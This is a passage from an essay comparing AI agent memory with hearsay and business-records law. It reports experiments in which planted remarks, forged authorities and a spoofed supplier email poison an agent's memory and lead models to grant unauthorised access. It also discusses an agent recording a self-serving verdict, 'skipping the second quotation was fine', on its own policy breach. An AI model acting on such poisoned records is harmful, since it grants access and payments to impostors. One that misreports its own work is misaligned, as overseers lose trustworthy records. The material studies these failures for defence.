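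Kwon ran such remarks through three memory systems. Two of them, mem0 and LangMem, use a language model to rewrite conversations as short facts. Both turned every planted remark into a standalone fact, such as "Alice was promoted to admin around June 19, 2026", with no sign that it was only something a user had said. The third system stored every message word for word with its speaker and never turned a remark into an unattributed fact.

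This test is good evidence that the products drop attribution, but weak evidence that they drop expressions of doubt. The planted remarks were casual, although Kwon describes them as hedged. One reported the promotion as a "quick note for the records", and none contained a word like "probably". The test counted a record as laundered if it no longer attributed the claim to anyone, which could hardly happen in a store that keeps the speaker's label on every message.

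Two smaller tests examined whether memory systems preserve doubt. The graph-based system Zep received remarks about 12 people. It stored "rumor has it" remarks as flat fact for 11 of the 12, but never did this with "probably an admin". In the *FACTWASH* tests, mem0 received a rumor that Alice had admin access after a reorganization. It stored that she had gained access around late July or early August 2026, a date that was not in the original.

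Storing the exact words did not solve the problem by itself. When agents read the planted remark from the word-for-word store with no warning attached, Claude Sonnet 4.6 escalated the requests that Alice's real clearance didn't cover. The other four models treated the user's casual remark as settled and granted as many of those requests as they had with the rewritten fact.

### How agents respond to wording and source

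To find out what the agents were responding to, Kwon left out the memory systems and put one false claim, that Alice was an admin, directly into each model's input in different wordings. The table shows the share of all requests that each model wrongly granted. The highest possible score is 81%, because the false clearance made a difference for only that share of requests.

| Wording of the claim | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
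|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat statement | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| Flat statement, attributed to a user | 81% | 47% | 79% | 81% | 81% |
| Flat statement, attributed to a "system of record" | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| Alice is "probably" an admin | 0% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 24% |
| "Rumor has it" that Alice is an admin | 0% | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Recorded but never verified | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

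The models obeyed a flat statement just as readily without the forged "system of record" as with it. Telling them that the claim came from a user made little difference, except to Haiku. Sevier's mock jurors did respond to information about a claim's source, lowering their ratings as the account moved further from the eyewitness, even though its content stayed the same.

Expressions of doubt usually led the models to grant fewer requests, but four of the five granted as many when the claim was that Alice was "reportedly" an admin as when it was stated flatly. The models' written reasoning suggests different causes. GPT-4o-mini and Llama did not treat the word as a sign of doubt in any of the 19 grants that Kwon examined for each, even when their reasoning repeated it. Sonnet discussed the doubt in 18 of 19, noted that the clearance came from memory and not from a verified source, and granted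 access anyway.

One possible explanation is that the models prefer to grant requests, so Kwon reversed the test. Alice was now an admin, and the agent's input contained a false statement that she was only a viewer. When the statement was flat, all three models in this test consistently refused her access she was entitled to. In a separate test with an agent that approved expenses, the source again made no difference. Each model wrongly approved the same share of expenses whether an inflated budget figure came with no source, a user's name or a forged record.

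More capable models were less likely to act on hearsay. GPT-5.4, the strongest in the study, wrongly granted 5% of requests when the claim was worded as hearsay, against 54% for GPT-4o-mini. The leading models at the end of 2026 are more capable still and may reliably discount hearsay, but Kwon did not test them. They would also need their memory to keep the wording that marks a claim as hearsay.

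### Warnings, distrust and a second source

One remedy is to mark doubtful records as unverified. Kwon added such a tag to the facts that mem0 had stored, and wrong grants fell from 72% of requests to between 28% and 52%, depending on the model. But when the record was correct, the tag led Haiku to escalate 74% of requests that it could have decided, while Qwen escalated none.

A stronger instruction told the agent not to trust the record and to escalate any decision that depended on it. When the record was correct, every model escalated every request. The record was the only basis for a decision, so the instruction amounted to an order to escalate. It could still be a sensible emergency measure, but it leaves the agent no better off than if it had no memory.

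The agent did much better when it could check the record against another source. Kwon added a staff directory that correctly listed Alice as a viewer. Even without the instruction to distrust the record, all three models in this test denied the requests that exceeded her real clearance and granted the legitimate ones, with no escalations. The directory was correct by design, though, and an agent with two sources outside the test has to consider whether one was copied from the other.

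### A true remark that went out of date

The same failure can happen without an attacker or a liar. Kwon wrote conversations in which a user mentioned Alice's promotion and then moved on to other subjects. The promotion was real when the user mentioned it, but Alice later lost it.

If the user mentioned the change in the same conversation, mem0 and LangMem both updated the record, and the agent wrongly granted none of 16 requests. If the change happened somewhere the memory system had no access to, both products kept the old promotion as a fact. The agent, running on Sonnet 4.6, then wrongly granted 69% of requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem.

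None of Tribe's four dangers explains this error, because the user was clear, honest and right, and remembered the event correctly. The agent took a remark that proved what Alice's clearance was in June and used it to decide what her clearance was later. mem0's record contained an approximate date, so the agent could have noticed the record's age. But LangMem's record dated the promotion only as "last week", which stopped being informative once the week had passed.

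Kwon worked alone and created all of these scenarios, most of them in sets of 10 to 15. The models ran at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from their answers, though a repeat at 0.7 gave the same pattern. The percentages are therefore exact results for a small group of invented cases, and a company can't use them to estimate how often its own agents will make this mistake. By the end of the year, most of the models were also well behind the best available.

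### Detecting lost doubt

A memory system could compare each new record with its source to see whether any signs of doubt were lost. Kwon's FACTWASH, an open-source program published in August 2026, does this mostly with word lists. Its seven checks include whether the record has lost a denial, a condition, a hedge, a date or the name of whoever made the claim. If it can't match a record to any sentence in the source, it reports that it could not check the record.

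Word lists detect some of these losses well and others poorly. English has few explicit ways to say "not", so a list can cover nearly all of them, but people express doubt and attribution in far more ways. On sentences that other researchers had annotated, FACTWASH found 94% of the negations, 66% of the hedges and 49% of the attributions.

Longer lists of terms worked poorly on new examples. Kwon wrote a set of unusual hedges and attributions and added 40 terms to catch them, which raised detection on that set from 25% to 92%. On a new set in the same style, the program caught only 14%, and further work raised this to 29%. Asking a language model whether a single sentence contains a hedge or an attribution raised detection by 17 and 15 percentage points.

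A check that seems simpler is to show a model the source and the record and ask whether the record would mislead a later reader. When Claude Haiku 4.5 did this for 44 real records, it flagged no good ones but missed 14 of the 20 that a person had marked as bad. Its explanations show that it often approved a record because the "core fact" had survived, even though the record's only fault was that it left out the source's doubt.

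How much a company needs such a check depends on what its agents read. Of 20 bad records from conversations that Kwon wrote to contain hearsay, 11 had lost a hedge, an attribution or something similar. Of 29 bad records that a language model wrote from real business emails, two had. The other 27 had other errors, such as the invented job for Lynn and Steve. Kwon labelled the emails alone and agreed with the original labels only 70% of the time on a second pass, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the difference between the two settings is large. For a purchasing agent that mostly reads email, false facts may be a bigger problem than missing hedges and attributions.

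The program also checked mem0's own records, flagging five of the eight made from hedged hearsay and one of the five made from confident statements. The last flag was a false alarm, so a flag is better treated as a reason to review the record than as proof.

### Labelled fields and remarks in brackets

Keeping doubt in memory may be easier than detecting its loss. In the June study, Kwon told the fact-extracting model to preserve any hedge or attribution. For hedged remarks, the rate of wrong grants fell from 45% to 10%, and confident, authoritative statements remained as usable as before. The model still removed some hedges.

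*Explicit, Not Longer* (Kwon, 2026) looked at the format of the record instead. The experiment used 60 claims about topics such as projects, medicine and scheduling, each written in two versions with the same content. One version put the source and certainty in brackets after the claim, as in "(per Y; unconfirmed)", and the other put them on separate lines labelled "source" and "certainty". A model then had to compress the claim and seven unrelated notes into 25 words, or sometimes 12. Another copy of the model, which saw only the result, judged whether the claim now looked like an established fact, looked qualified, or had disappeared.

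| Model and set of claims | Doubt survived from brackets | Doubt survived from labelled fields |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5, original 60 claims | 14.4% | 30.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5, original 60 claims | 40.8% | 56.1% |
| Haiku 4.5, 60 new claims | 13.1% | 28.6% |

Labelled fields kept about 15 points more in each case. Kwon published a prediction and a rule for judging it before testing the new claims, which makes it less likely that the first result came from a lucky choice of examples. That precaution mattered because an earlier test with only ten claims had found almost no difference. The advantage was small when the model had more room, so it applies mainly to heavy compression.

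Kwon then changed one feature of the format at a time to find out why it worked. Labels added 9.7 points on Haiku and 12.8 on Sonnet. Adding words that carried no information about the source helped neither model. Writing the source and certainty as full sentences added 12.5 points on Haiku and almost nothing on Sonnet, while removing the brackets helped Sonnet more. Nobody knows why two models from the same company got the same gain from different changes. Kwon also rescored the results with a program that uses no model. This confirmed the overall advantage of fields but not the effect of the labels, which the program's word lists don't cover.

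Even in labelled fields, the better format, about 70% of the claims on Haiku either disappeared or lost their stated doubt. A developer can avoid most of this loss by keeping the fields outside the text that the model rewrites, as Louck's system does with its origin labels. Ordinary software would then copy the other fields unchanged, however much the model compressed the claim.

The grammar of some human languages similarly requires speakers to mark how they know something, according to work by the linguist Alexandra Aikhenvald that Kwon cites. A speaker can't say that Alice became an admin without indicating whether they saw it, inferred it or heard it from someone. In English this information is optional, so a model shortening a text can drop "reportedly" and still have a complete sentence. If records have a required source field, a program can detect the omission and reject the record.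 The source given can still be false, just as a speaker of one of these languages can claim to have seen what they only heard about.

### A format for records of what others said

Kwon's format has one field each for the claim, its source, its certainty and the date when it was true. Rule 805 is a reason to list every declarant in the chain and how each one knew. This would also help with Kwon's worst cases, which often involved sources that disagreed. In one, the sales team said that the Helsinki office managed a client, while the account plan named Berlin, and a single source field had no good way to hold both. Kwon has not tested a version with several source fields.

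A record needs separate entries for how certain the declarant sounded and whether somebody else confirmed the statement, because a thief who wants money will sound certain. Record B might then look like this, with an invented date.

| Field | Content for record B |
|---|---|
| Claim | Delmar Fittings may have a new bank account ending in 0926 |
| Declarants | An unidentified person using Delmar's email address, who gave no basis for the claim; then the purchasing agent, which read the email |
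| Declarant's certainty | Stated without any doubt |
| Confirmation | None |
| Date | Email of April 2; nobody has checked since |

The claim itself includes the word "may" because agents in the June study paid more attention to doubt in the sentence than to a tag beside it. The agent can see from the date that a record is old, but not whether the fact has changed. The record should keep its link to the email because an agent can't tell from a field what an ambiguous sentence meant.

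This format can't prevent a confident lie. Kwon tried four forged authorities, including a false confirmation from the personnel department and a false security audit, and all five models obeyed each of them as they would a plain fact. A memory system that recorded such a message faithfully would preserve its confidence too. The format also can't stop the model that fills in the fields from marking a rumour as certain or adding a claim the source never made. A program can easily detect an empty field, but it can detect a wrong one only when it recognizes the doubt in the original.

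It is also unclear whether an agent would act on the fields. The compression experiment measured whether doubt survived, but not what an agent did with it, and in the June study several models were given the speaker's label and ignored it. The empty confirmation field is therefore the most useful entry in record B for the purchasing agent, because the payment software can check it without relying on the model.

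## Records made in the routine of a business

Record A in the purchasing agent's memory comes from the company's accounting software, which lists Delmar's invoice 2207 as paid on March 3. If an accounts clerk typed that entry, it is hearsay, with the dangers of relying on someone nobody can question. Courts usually admit such entries anyway, under an exception for the regular records of a business. Entries that software generates on its own raise a separate question.

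The exception began as the common-law "shop book" rule, according to *§ 33.10 Business Records*. Judges used to expect everyone who had gathered, passed on or written down the information to testify or have their absence explained. The official notes printed with the *Rules of Evidence* call this requirement "burdensome and crippling". Congress dropped it for federal courts in 1936, and Rule 803(6) continues that approach.

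### The conditions in Rule 803(6)

In the text that the House Judiciary Committee prints, the rule covers records of acts, events, conditions, opinions and diagnoses. It sets five conditions:

1. Someone with knowledge made the record, or supplied the information for it, at or near the time of the event.
2. An organization kept the record in the course of a regular activity.
3. Making such a record was a regular practice of that activity.
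4. A witness who knows how the organization keeps its records, or a written certificate, shows that the first three conditions hold.
5. The opponent does not show that the source of the information, or the way the record came to be made, indicates a lack of trustworthiness.

The first condition doesn't require a company to name the person with knowledge. A Senate committee explained that the company need only show a regular practice of relying on such people, such as basing stock entries on information from whoever receives the goods. The second condition covers more than commerce. The House wanted to limit the exception to businesses, but the Senate objected that this might exclude schools, churches and hospitals, whose records are just as trustworthy. The third condition is separate from the second because a company may buy parts every week but write a memo about a purchase only once.

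The fifth condition did not always specify who had to prove a lack of trustworthiness, as shown by the earlier version of Rule 803 printed in the U.S. Code's *Rule 802. The Rule Against Hearsay* (2011). A 2014 amendment gave that task to the opponent. An agent consulting its own memory has no opponent, so the memory system itself has to look for signs that a record is untrustworthy.

Record A should pass if a clerk enters each payment on the day the company makes it. Rule 803(7) also lets a party use a missing entry as evidence that something didn't happen. If the accounting software shows no payment for an invoice, the company probably hasn't paid it. But this works only when an organization regularly records every event of that kind. An agent can't conclude from an empty search that nobody paid if it saves only what seems useful or if, like Copilot, it loses records that go unused for 28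 days.

### Why courts trust routine records

The drafters' note gives four reasons why business records are accurate. Companies check them systematically, regular work produces habits of precision, the business itself relies on them, and employees have a duty to get them right.

Checking is the most convincing of these, but it catches only mistakes that somebody has a reason to notice. A supplier will complain if the company forgets to pay, but may keep quiet if it pays twice.

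Habit makes entries consistent but not necessarily accurate. A clerk who misreads a tax table will repeat the mistake on every invoice. Consistency is even weaker evidence of accuracy for software, because a program can write a record after every task whether or not the content is right.

A business that relies on its records has a reason to keep them accurate, since a company with wrong accounts will order the wrong goods and chase the wrong debts. But the loss has to reach someone who can correct the records. A language model loses nothing when a later session acts on its false note, and the company using the model may never connect its loss with the note.

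The effect of a duty to keep accurate records depends on what happens to people who neglect it. The duty can even make records less accurate when employees report on themselves. For example, a warehouse worker who has to log every box they damage has a reason to leave some out.

### The bystander and the engineer

A police officer who writes down what a bystander says about a collision has a duty to report it accurately, but the bystander has no such duty. In *Johnson v. Lutz* (1930), New York's highest court held such a report inadmissible, and the federal rule's drafters followed that decision. They explained in their note that careful recording is "of no avail" when the person supplying the information isn't acting in the regular course of business.

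Record B, the note about Delmar's new bank account, has the same weakness. Even if the agent takes notes on every supplier's email promptly and in the same format, nobody has shown that the sender of this email was a Delmar employee doing their regular job.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943) concerned a collision at a railroad crossing in Massachusetts. Two days after the accident, the train's engineer gave a statement to an assistant superintendent of the railroad and a representative of the state's Public Utilities Commission. The engineer died before the trial, and the railroad's trustees offered the statement in their defence. The Court upheld its exclusion, reasoning that even if a railroad takes a statement after every accident, such statements are used mainly in lawsuits rather than in running trains.

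The lower appeals court had also excluded the statement, but for a different reason: it was "dripping with motivations to misrepresent". Judge Clark objected in dissent that hardly any grocer's account book could pass that test. A grocer's book records what customers owe, so the grocer gains if a court believes it, and courts had never excluded records merely for being self-serving. The drafters saw no way to write a precise rule about motive, so they chose to admit regular records in general and let judges exclude the untrustworthy ones.

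Some courts have considered which party is offering the record, which matters because a record is easier to believe when it hurts the side that commissioned it. In the drafters' examples, one court excluded a doctor's report on an injured person when the party that had requested the report offered it as evidence, and another admitted such a report when the opposing party offered it.

### Notes that a witness reads aloud

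Rule 803(5) covers a witness's own notes, even if they have nothing to do with a business. Suppose a driver wrote down another car's number plate after a collision and has since forgotten it. A lawyer may read the note to the jury if it meets these conditions:

- The driver once knew the number but can't now recall it well enough to testify fully and accurately.
- The driver made or adopted the note while the memory was fresh.
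- The note accurately reflects what the driver knew.

The jury hears the note read aloud but doesn't receive it as an exhibit unless the opposing party offers it. The note therefore replaces the missing testimony, which jurors would also have heard rather than read.

The drafters acknowledged that forgetting does not make a note more accurate. They required it because lawyers, investigators and insurance adjusters would otherwise be encouraged to prepare careful written statements for use at trial.

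If the driver looks at the note and then remembers the number, Rule 612 applies instead. The driver testifies from memory, and this testimony is the evidence. The opposing party may inspect the note, question the driver about it and introduce any part that relates to the testimony. If the driver consulted the note before testifying, the opposing party has these rights only if the court decides justice requires it.

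A note can't refresh an agent's memory in this way, because the model has no recollection of the earlier session to revive. Nor can the agent vouch in a new session that the note was accurate, as a witness who has forgotten the events sometimes can. But it can use the note as a lead, as Copilot does with its records about code. After reading Record A, for example, the agent could query the accounting software again and base its decision on the new result.

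### What a memory system can check at writing

Most of the conditions in Rule 803(6) correspond to something software can store or test when it writes a record. It has to do this then, because a later session can't reconstruct the model's input.

| Condition | What the software can store or test | A record with a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Made near the time | The times of the event and of the writing, in separate fields | A note written today about an order from last month |
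| From someone with knowledge | Whether the model saw the original document or tool result, or only another account of it | Record C, if the other agent worked from a colleague's account of the approval |
| A source acting in the regular course | Whether the information came from a company system, an employee responsible for the subject or an outsider | Record B, from an unverified email |
| A regular practice | Whether a fixed event, such as each payment, triggered the writing, or the model chose to write | Record B, if the agent saved it because it seemed useful |
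| No sign of untrustworthiness | Whether the writer is judging its own work or excusing a departure from policy | Record D |

The final check needs some judgment, but a crude version is easy to build. The software can mark any lesson as a self-assessment if the agent that wrote it also did the task.

### The agent's report on its own success

The agent wrote Record D, "Skipping the second quotation was fine", after an earlier order. If the system prompts the agent for a lesson after every task, the record was made soon after the order and as part of a regular practice. The rule also allows opinions such as "fine".

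The agent's lack of knowledge is a more serious problem. The agent knows what it paid and perhaps when the parts arrived, but not what another supplier would have charged, because it never asked. If "fine" means the company paid a fair price, the agent had no basis for writing it.

Record D also resembles the engineer's statement in *Palmer*, since both come from someone assessing their own conduct after something that may need an excuse. Company policy called for two quotations, and the purchasing agent obtained one. Unlike the engineer, the agent doesn't expect a lawsuit. But the drafters read the Supreme Court's emphasis on routine as a concern about whether the writer had a reason to be accurate, and nothing in the agent's job rewards it for recording its mistakes.

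The two courts' reasons for excluding the engineer's statement would lead to different results for a lesson that the agent writes after every order to guide its later purchases. Writing the lesson is part of the ordinary work of buying parts, so the Supreme Court's reasoning might admit it, but the lower court's concern about motive would count against it. The lower court's approach suits agents better, because a developer can make any kind of record routine by adding one line to a prompt.

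The agent could avoid the problem by storing what happened and leaving out its verdict. The record would include the order number, the single quotation, the price, the delivery date and the fact that nobody compared prices. A later session could then see that the order did not test whether to skip the second quotation.

### Storing every task

Keeping bad records eventually hurts a business, so it has a reason to keep accurate ones. A developer could try to create a similar pressure for an agent by checking how its tasks turn out and using the results to decide what stays in memory.

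*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested this with three agents, one that answered questions about hospital records, one that planned a car's path and one that identified network attacks. Each started with 100 to 180 stored examples and then worked through 1,200 to 2,392 tasks, using GPT-4o-mini in most experiments. The researchers compared four rules for adding finished tasks to memory.

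| What the agent added | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every task | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Tasks that a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Tasks that passed a check against the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

The percentages are the agents' success rates. The agents that stored every task kept records most regularly, and they made each record promptly and from direct knowledge. They still did worst in all three settings, though the difference on network attacks was trivial.

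This happens because agents imitate their records. The more closely a new task resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output, including any mistakes. If the system then saved the new output, later outputs could copy the mistakes from it too. To measure this in the driving agent, the researchers kept the same retrieved examples but replaced the stored paths with correct ones. Agents with the corrected examples did better, and their lead grew over time when the system had stored every task or only those a model approved. When the system had checked each path against the correct one before storing it, the lead shrank and eventually disappeared.

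The results for hospital records partly support self-assessment. Approval there was only the agent's own signal that it had completed the task, yet storing only approved tasks more than doubled accuracy compared with storing everything. The signal probably screened out many runs that had plainly failed. In the driving test, however, relying on a model's approval was worse than adding nothing.

Xiong and colleagues also tried deleting any record that had guided at least five tasks if the average result was too low. When the system checked results against correct answers, deletion raised success from 38.9% to 42.7% on hospital records, from 50.9% to 51.8% on driving and from 63.3% to 67.7% on network attacks. When a model judged the results instead, hospital accuracy rose slightly, but driving fell from 37.0% to 34.0% and network attacks from 60.7% to 53.1%.

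Feedback from outcomes can therefore partly replace a business's incentive to keep accurate records, provided that the feedback is correct. The researchers describe their strict check as human evaluation, but they simulated it with answers they already had. A purchasing agent will seldom have such reliable answers to check against.

### Lessons that return after deletion

An error in a lesson like record D can also survive the lesson's removal. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how an agent follows a bad lesson and the log of that task then contains the bad action. When the agent later draws new lessons from the log, it may write down the same error again.

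Their experiment covered simulated household chores, online shopping and elementary science, with three models. Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 practice tasks. After each round, the researchers froze its memory and tested it on separate tasks. These are the average success rates after the last round:

| What the agent kept | Success |
|---|---|
| No memory | 40.6% |
| Lessons | 49.0% |
| Full logs and lessons | 49.3% |
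| Full logs | 53.5% |
| Full logs, with guidance written for each task and then discarded | 59.9% |

Stored lessons were better than no memory, but adding them to the logs made agents worse on average. The design in the last row also used past results to decide whether to write guidance and what kind, so its lead doesn't come only from discarding the guidance. In a narrower test, discarding the guidance beat keeping it for reuse in all four settings, by 3.3 to 28 percentage points.

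The evidence that errors return in new lessons is weaker. The researchers flagged a lesson if agents succeeded at least five percentage points less often on test tasks that retrieved it than on those that didn't. In most of the six settings they examined, lessons with a flagged ancestor were more likely to be flagged, and the largest gap was 55 points. But hard tasks could produce this pattern without any inherited error, since a lesson about hard tasks will look bad and so will its successors. The paper also doesn't report how many lessons were in each group.

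Feedback from outcomes did less well here than in the work of Xiong and colleagues. One comparison system, adapted from a method called AutoRefine, scored each lesson by the success of the tasks that had used it and regularly deleted the lowest-scoring lessons. It averaged 46.7%, slightly below the agents that simply kept lessons. The system differed in other ways too, so the deletions may not explain the lower result. Still, such a score credits a lesson whenever it is in the model's input during a success, even if the lesson did not contribute to that success.

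Checking lessons before storing them looked more promising. When a stronger model, GPT-5.5, reviewed each new lesson in one shopping test, the final success rate of an agent that kept lessons rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. But when Wang and colleagues gave the approved lessons to the agent that normally discards its guidance, its success rate fell from 56.0% to 44.0%. Even approved lessons may do harm if the agent already has the logs.

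### A false statement followed for 12 turns

An error can also stay in memory after it has disappeared from an agent's answers. In *When Errors Become Memories*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 144 conversations of 15 turns each and planted a false statement in the model's third reply. They compared the next 12 turns with the same turns in a version of the conversation where that reply was correct. In the main setup, the system updated its memory after every turn.

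With one small model, the planted statement raised the share of replies containing the error by 58 percentage points on the next turn, but by only 4 points at the end. With another, the effect fell from 64 points to 7. The effect shrank partly because the conversation moved on to other subjects. The error lasted longer in the stored memory, and the models still repeated it when the researchers asked about the fact directly. Someone who watched only the ordinary replies would have concluded too early that the problem was over.

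The researchers kept only conversations in which the system had stored the false statement, 125 for the first model and 120 for the second. The experiment therefore measures how long a stored error lasts, not how often a system stores one.

They also tested repairs with the first model, starting three turns after the error. Restoring the conversation to its correct version removed 27.5% of the remaining effect, restoring the memory removed 70.2%, and restoring both removed 98.3%. A company could do the same only if it knew when the error entered and had a clean copy from before then.

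The memory's format also mattered. A system that continually rewrote its memory gradually lost the error, while one that stored each exchange separately kept it. Full logs helped the agents in Wang and colleagues' experiment, but the error's persistence here suggests that systems with such logs also need a way to mark old entries as wrong.

### Regular writing and regular checking

Writing records regularly did not predict reliability in any of these three studies. In the first, the agents that stored every task did worst. In the second, agents that learned from the same practice tasks differed widely depending on what they kept. In the third, a system that updated its memory every turn stored a false statement during these routine updates. None of the researchers varied regularity alone, so regularity may still have some value. The clearest gains came from regularly checking records against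 correct answers, and regular checking is also the most convincing of the four reasons for trusting a business's books.

For record D, the check would have to measure price, because a second quotation protects the company from paying too much, and an on-time delivery doesn't show whether the company overpaid. To find out whether it could relax its policy, the company could have the agent collect and compare two quotations on a random sample of orders. Suppose the first supplier's price averaged 4% above the better offer. If the company spent $500,000 a year on such orders, skipping the second quotation would cost it about $20,000, which it could weigh against the time saved. Until somebody has made this comparison, the agent should ask for the second quotation.

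## Presuming that a machine's records are correct

If a clerk typed the payment entry behind record A, a court would treat it as a business record. But the accounting software may have automatically marked Delmar's invoice 2207 as paid when it sent the bank transfer. In that case no person stated that the company had paid, so US courts often hold that the hearsay rule doesn't apply.

### A tack on a map

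In 2003 the US Border Patrol arrested Paciano Lizarraga-Tirado in a remote area near the Mexican border. He had been deported before, so he was guilty of illegal re-entry if he was on the American side. He said he had been in Mexico, waiting for instructions from a smuggler. An officer testified that she had recorded their position with a handheld GPS device, and prosecutors showed a Google Earth image with a digital tack at those coordinates, north of the border.

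In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), the Ninth Circuit held that neither a Google Earth satellite image nor the tack marking coordinates on it was hearsay. The image, like a photograph, makes no assertion. The tack does assert that the coordinates belong at that spot, and it would have been hearsay if a person had placed it by hand. Nobody at the trial had explained how it got there, so the appeals court took judicial notice that the program had placed it automatically, meaning it accepted this fact without proof because reliable sources confirmed it. CIO's *US court allows Google Earth image as evidence* quotes the opinion as saying, "The real work is done by the computer program itself." Under Rule 801 only a person can make a statement, so the tack was not hearsay.

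This reasoning removes the hearsay objection but doesn't show that the tack was in the right place. The court accepted that a machine can malfunction or someone can tamper with it, but said the authentication rules deal with those problems. Lizarraga-Tirado had not raised authentication at his trial, so nobody had tested the program's accuracy there.

### Accuracy as a question of authentication

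Rule 901(b)(9) lets a party authenticate a machine's output by describing the process or system and showing that "it produces an accurate result." Since 2017, Rule 902(13) has let a qualified person certify this in writing, as long as the other side gets the same notice as for certified copies.

Because Rule 901(b)(9) is part of the rule on authentication, the judge only has to decide whether a jury could reasonably find the process accurate, though the wording sounds more demanding. Edward Imwinkelried, a law professor, wants to repeal it for this reason. The other examples in Rule 901(b) connect a particular item to its source, while this one concerns whether a method works, which courts otherwise examine more strictly under the rule on experts.

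*On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*, looked at how federal courts use the rule. It found only 19 opinions from January 2020 to April 2026 that fitted its criteria, and the party offering the evidence had relied on the rule in only two of them. Some courts did ask about accuracy, including one in Mississippi that rejected certificates for data on a UPS truck's movements because they didn't address the accuracy of the system that produced the data. Other parties got similar evidence admitted through a witness who knew the device, without having to show that the device was accurate.

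A certificate under Rule 902(13) also leaves the other side free to argue that the output is wrong. Furman quotes the official note to that rule, under which certification "does not preclude an objection that the information produced is unreliable." Similarly, a signature from the accounting tool would show only that the tool returned record A, and the agent would still need a reason to think the entry correct.

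### How machines go wrong

*Machine Testimony* (Roth, 2017) argues that some machine output depends on the credibility of its source, much as a person's statement does. A machine can't forget or have a dishonest character, but Roth describes three "black box" dangers that can mislead whoever relies on it. The examples here apply these dangers to the accounting software.

| Danger | How record A could be wrong |
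|---|---|
| The machine gives false output by design | A programmer made the software show late payments as on time |
| The output is imprecise or ambiguous | "Paid" means that the software sent the transfer, not that Delmar's bank received it |
| The machine analyses the event wrongly | The software matched a payment to the wrong invoice because the amounts were the same |

People can cause these errors when they program the machine, enter data or operate it, and so can wear and the machine's surroundings. Roth therefore rejects the idea that the programmer or operator is the real source of the output. Roth also warns that questioning an operator who only reads out a result can give the false impression that the result has been scrutinized.

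Some machines, such as email servers, only pass on what people write. In Record A, a clerk probably typed the invoice number and the amount, while the software added the payment date. A label that gives the source as "accounting tool" doesn't show which details came from the clerk and which from the software.

Roth doesn't want a broad ban on machine evidence, partly because people turned to machines to avoid human failings. Roth favours testing machines before use, letting the other side try them with different inputs, and disclosing their earlier output. For a breath-alcohol machine, that would include the stored data from its other tests.

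### England's section 69 and its repeal

In England, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 used to require proof that a computer was working before a court could admit a document it had produced. The party offering the document had to show that there were no reasonable grounds for believing that improper use of the computer had made the document inaccurate. The party also had to show that the computer had been operating properly at all relevant times, or that any fault could not have affected the document or its accuracy.

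In practice, it could be easy to prove that a machine had been working. In *R v Shephard* (1993), a shoplifting case, the House of Lords accepted a store detective's evidence that the shop's tills had been working, even though the detective was not a computer expert.

The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, recommended repealing section 69 in 1997. It argued that the section did nothing about the main cause of wrong output, which was people entering wrong data, and that compliance was becoming harder as computer systems grew more complex. Parliament passed the repeal in 1999, and it took effect in April 2000.

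Courts then fell back on a common-law presumption that a machine was working properly at the relevant time unless there is evidence to the contrary. According to the Law Commission, this presumption should be fairly easy to rebut. Once there is evidence that a computer may have been faulty, the prosecution has to prove beyond reasonable doubt that it was working.

### The Post Office and Horizon

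Around the time of the repeal, the Post Office was installing an accounting system called Horizon in its branches. The technology company Fujitsu ran it. Sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who managed most branches, soon reported shortfalls that they could not explain. The Post Office could bring its own prosecutions, and the presumption helped it in the following way:

1. Horizon showed that a branch should have held more cash than it did. The Post Office demanded the difference from the sub-postmaster, and in many cases also brought charges of theft or false accounting.
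2. At trial, the Post Office relied on Horizon's figures. Because of the presumption, it did not have to begin by proving that Horizon had worked.
3. To displace the presumption, the defendant needed some evidence of a fault.
4. Most of that evidence was in records held by Fujitsu, including a log of known errors. Sub-postmasters could see little beyond their own branch's figures.
5. If a defendant asked for Fujitsu's records, the prosecution could object that the request was too broad because it didn't identify a particular fault. But the defendant needed the records to identify one.
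6. Without evidence of a fault, the presumption stood, and the court treated the shortfall as a real loss for the defendant to explain.

Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, went through this in 2010. Her lawyers repeatedly asked for more information about Horizon and argued that she couldn't have a fair trial without it. The trial went ahead, the jury convicted her of stealing about £74,000, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant.

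About 550 claimants, most of them sub-postmasters, later sued the Post Office. In *Bates v Post Office* (2019), the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls many times. The judge, Peter Fraser, described the version in use until 2010 as "not remotely robust". Fujitsu's staff could also change a branch's accounts without the sub-postmaster's knowledge.

Between 1999 and 2015, UK courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that used Horizon data. The Post Office prosecuted about 700 of them. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Misra's, and said the Post Office had "effectively sought to reverse the burden of proof". An Act of Parliament quashed hundreds more in May 2024.

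The presumption wasn't the only cause. The Post Office also failed in its duty as a prosecutor to disclose material that could help the defence. In 2013 one of its own barristers advised that a Fujitsu engineer who gave expert evidence for the prosecution had known of bugs and not revealed them. Section 69 might not have saved the defendants, since a witness like the store detective could have said that Horizon seemed to be working. But the presumption made the missing disclosure more damaging, because a court that saw no evidence of faults had to assume there were none.

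The Ministry of Justice ran a call for evidence from January to April 2025 on whether to change the presumption. Parliament could replace it by statute, and the higher courts could also modify it because it is a common-law rule.

### Why a small error rate can still mislead

A system can be right almost every time and still be poor evidence in the cases that reach a court. In a hypothetical network, 10,000 branches each balance their accounts once a month, which makes 120,000 accounts a year. If the software creates a false shortfall in one account out of 10,000, it will create 12 a year. If thefts cause another 12, half of the 24 shortfalls are the software's mistakes, even though it is right about 99.99% of the accounts.

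An investigator looks only at the shortfalls, so the relevant figure is 50%. The same applies when an agent checks a payment because it looks odd. Software errors are concentrated in odd cases, so a low error rate across all payments is a poor guide to the rate among odd ones.

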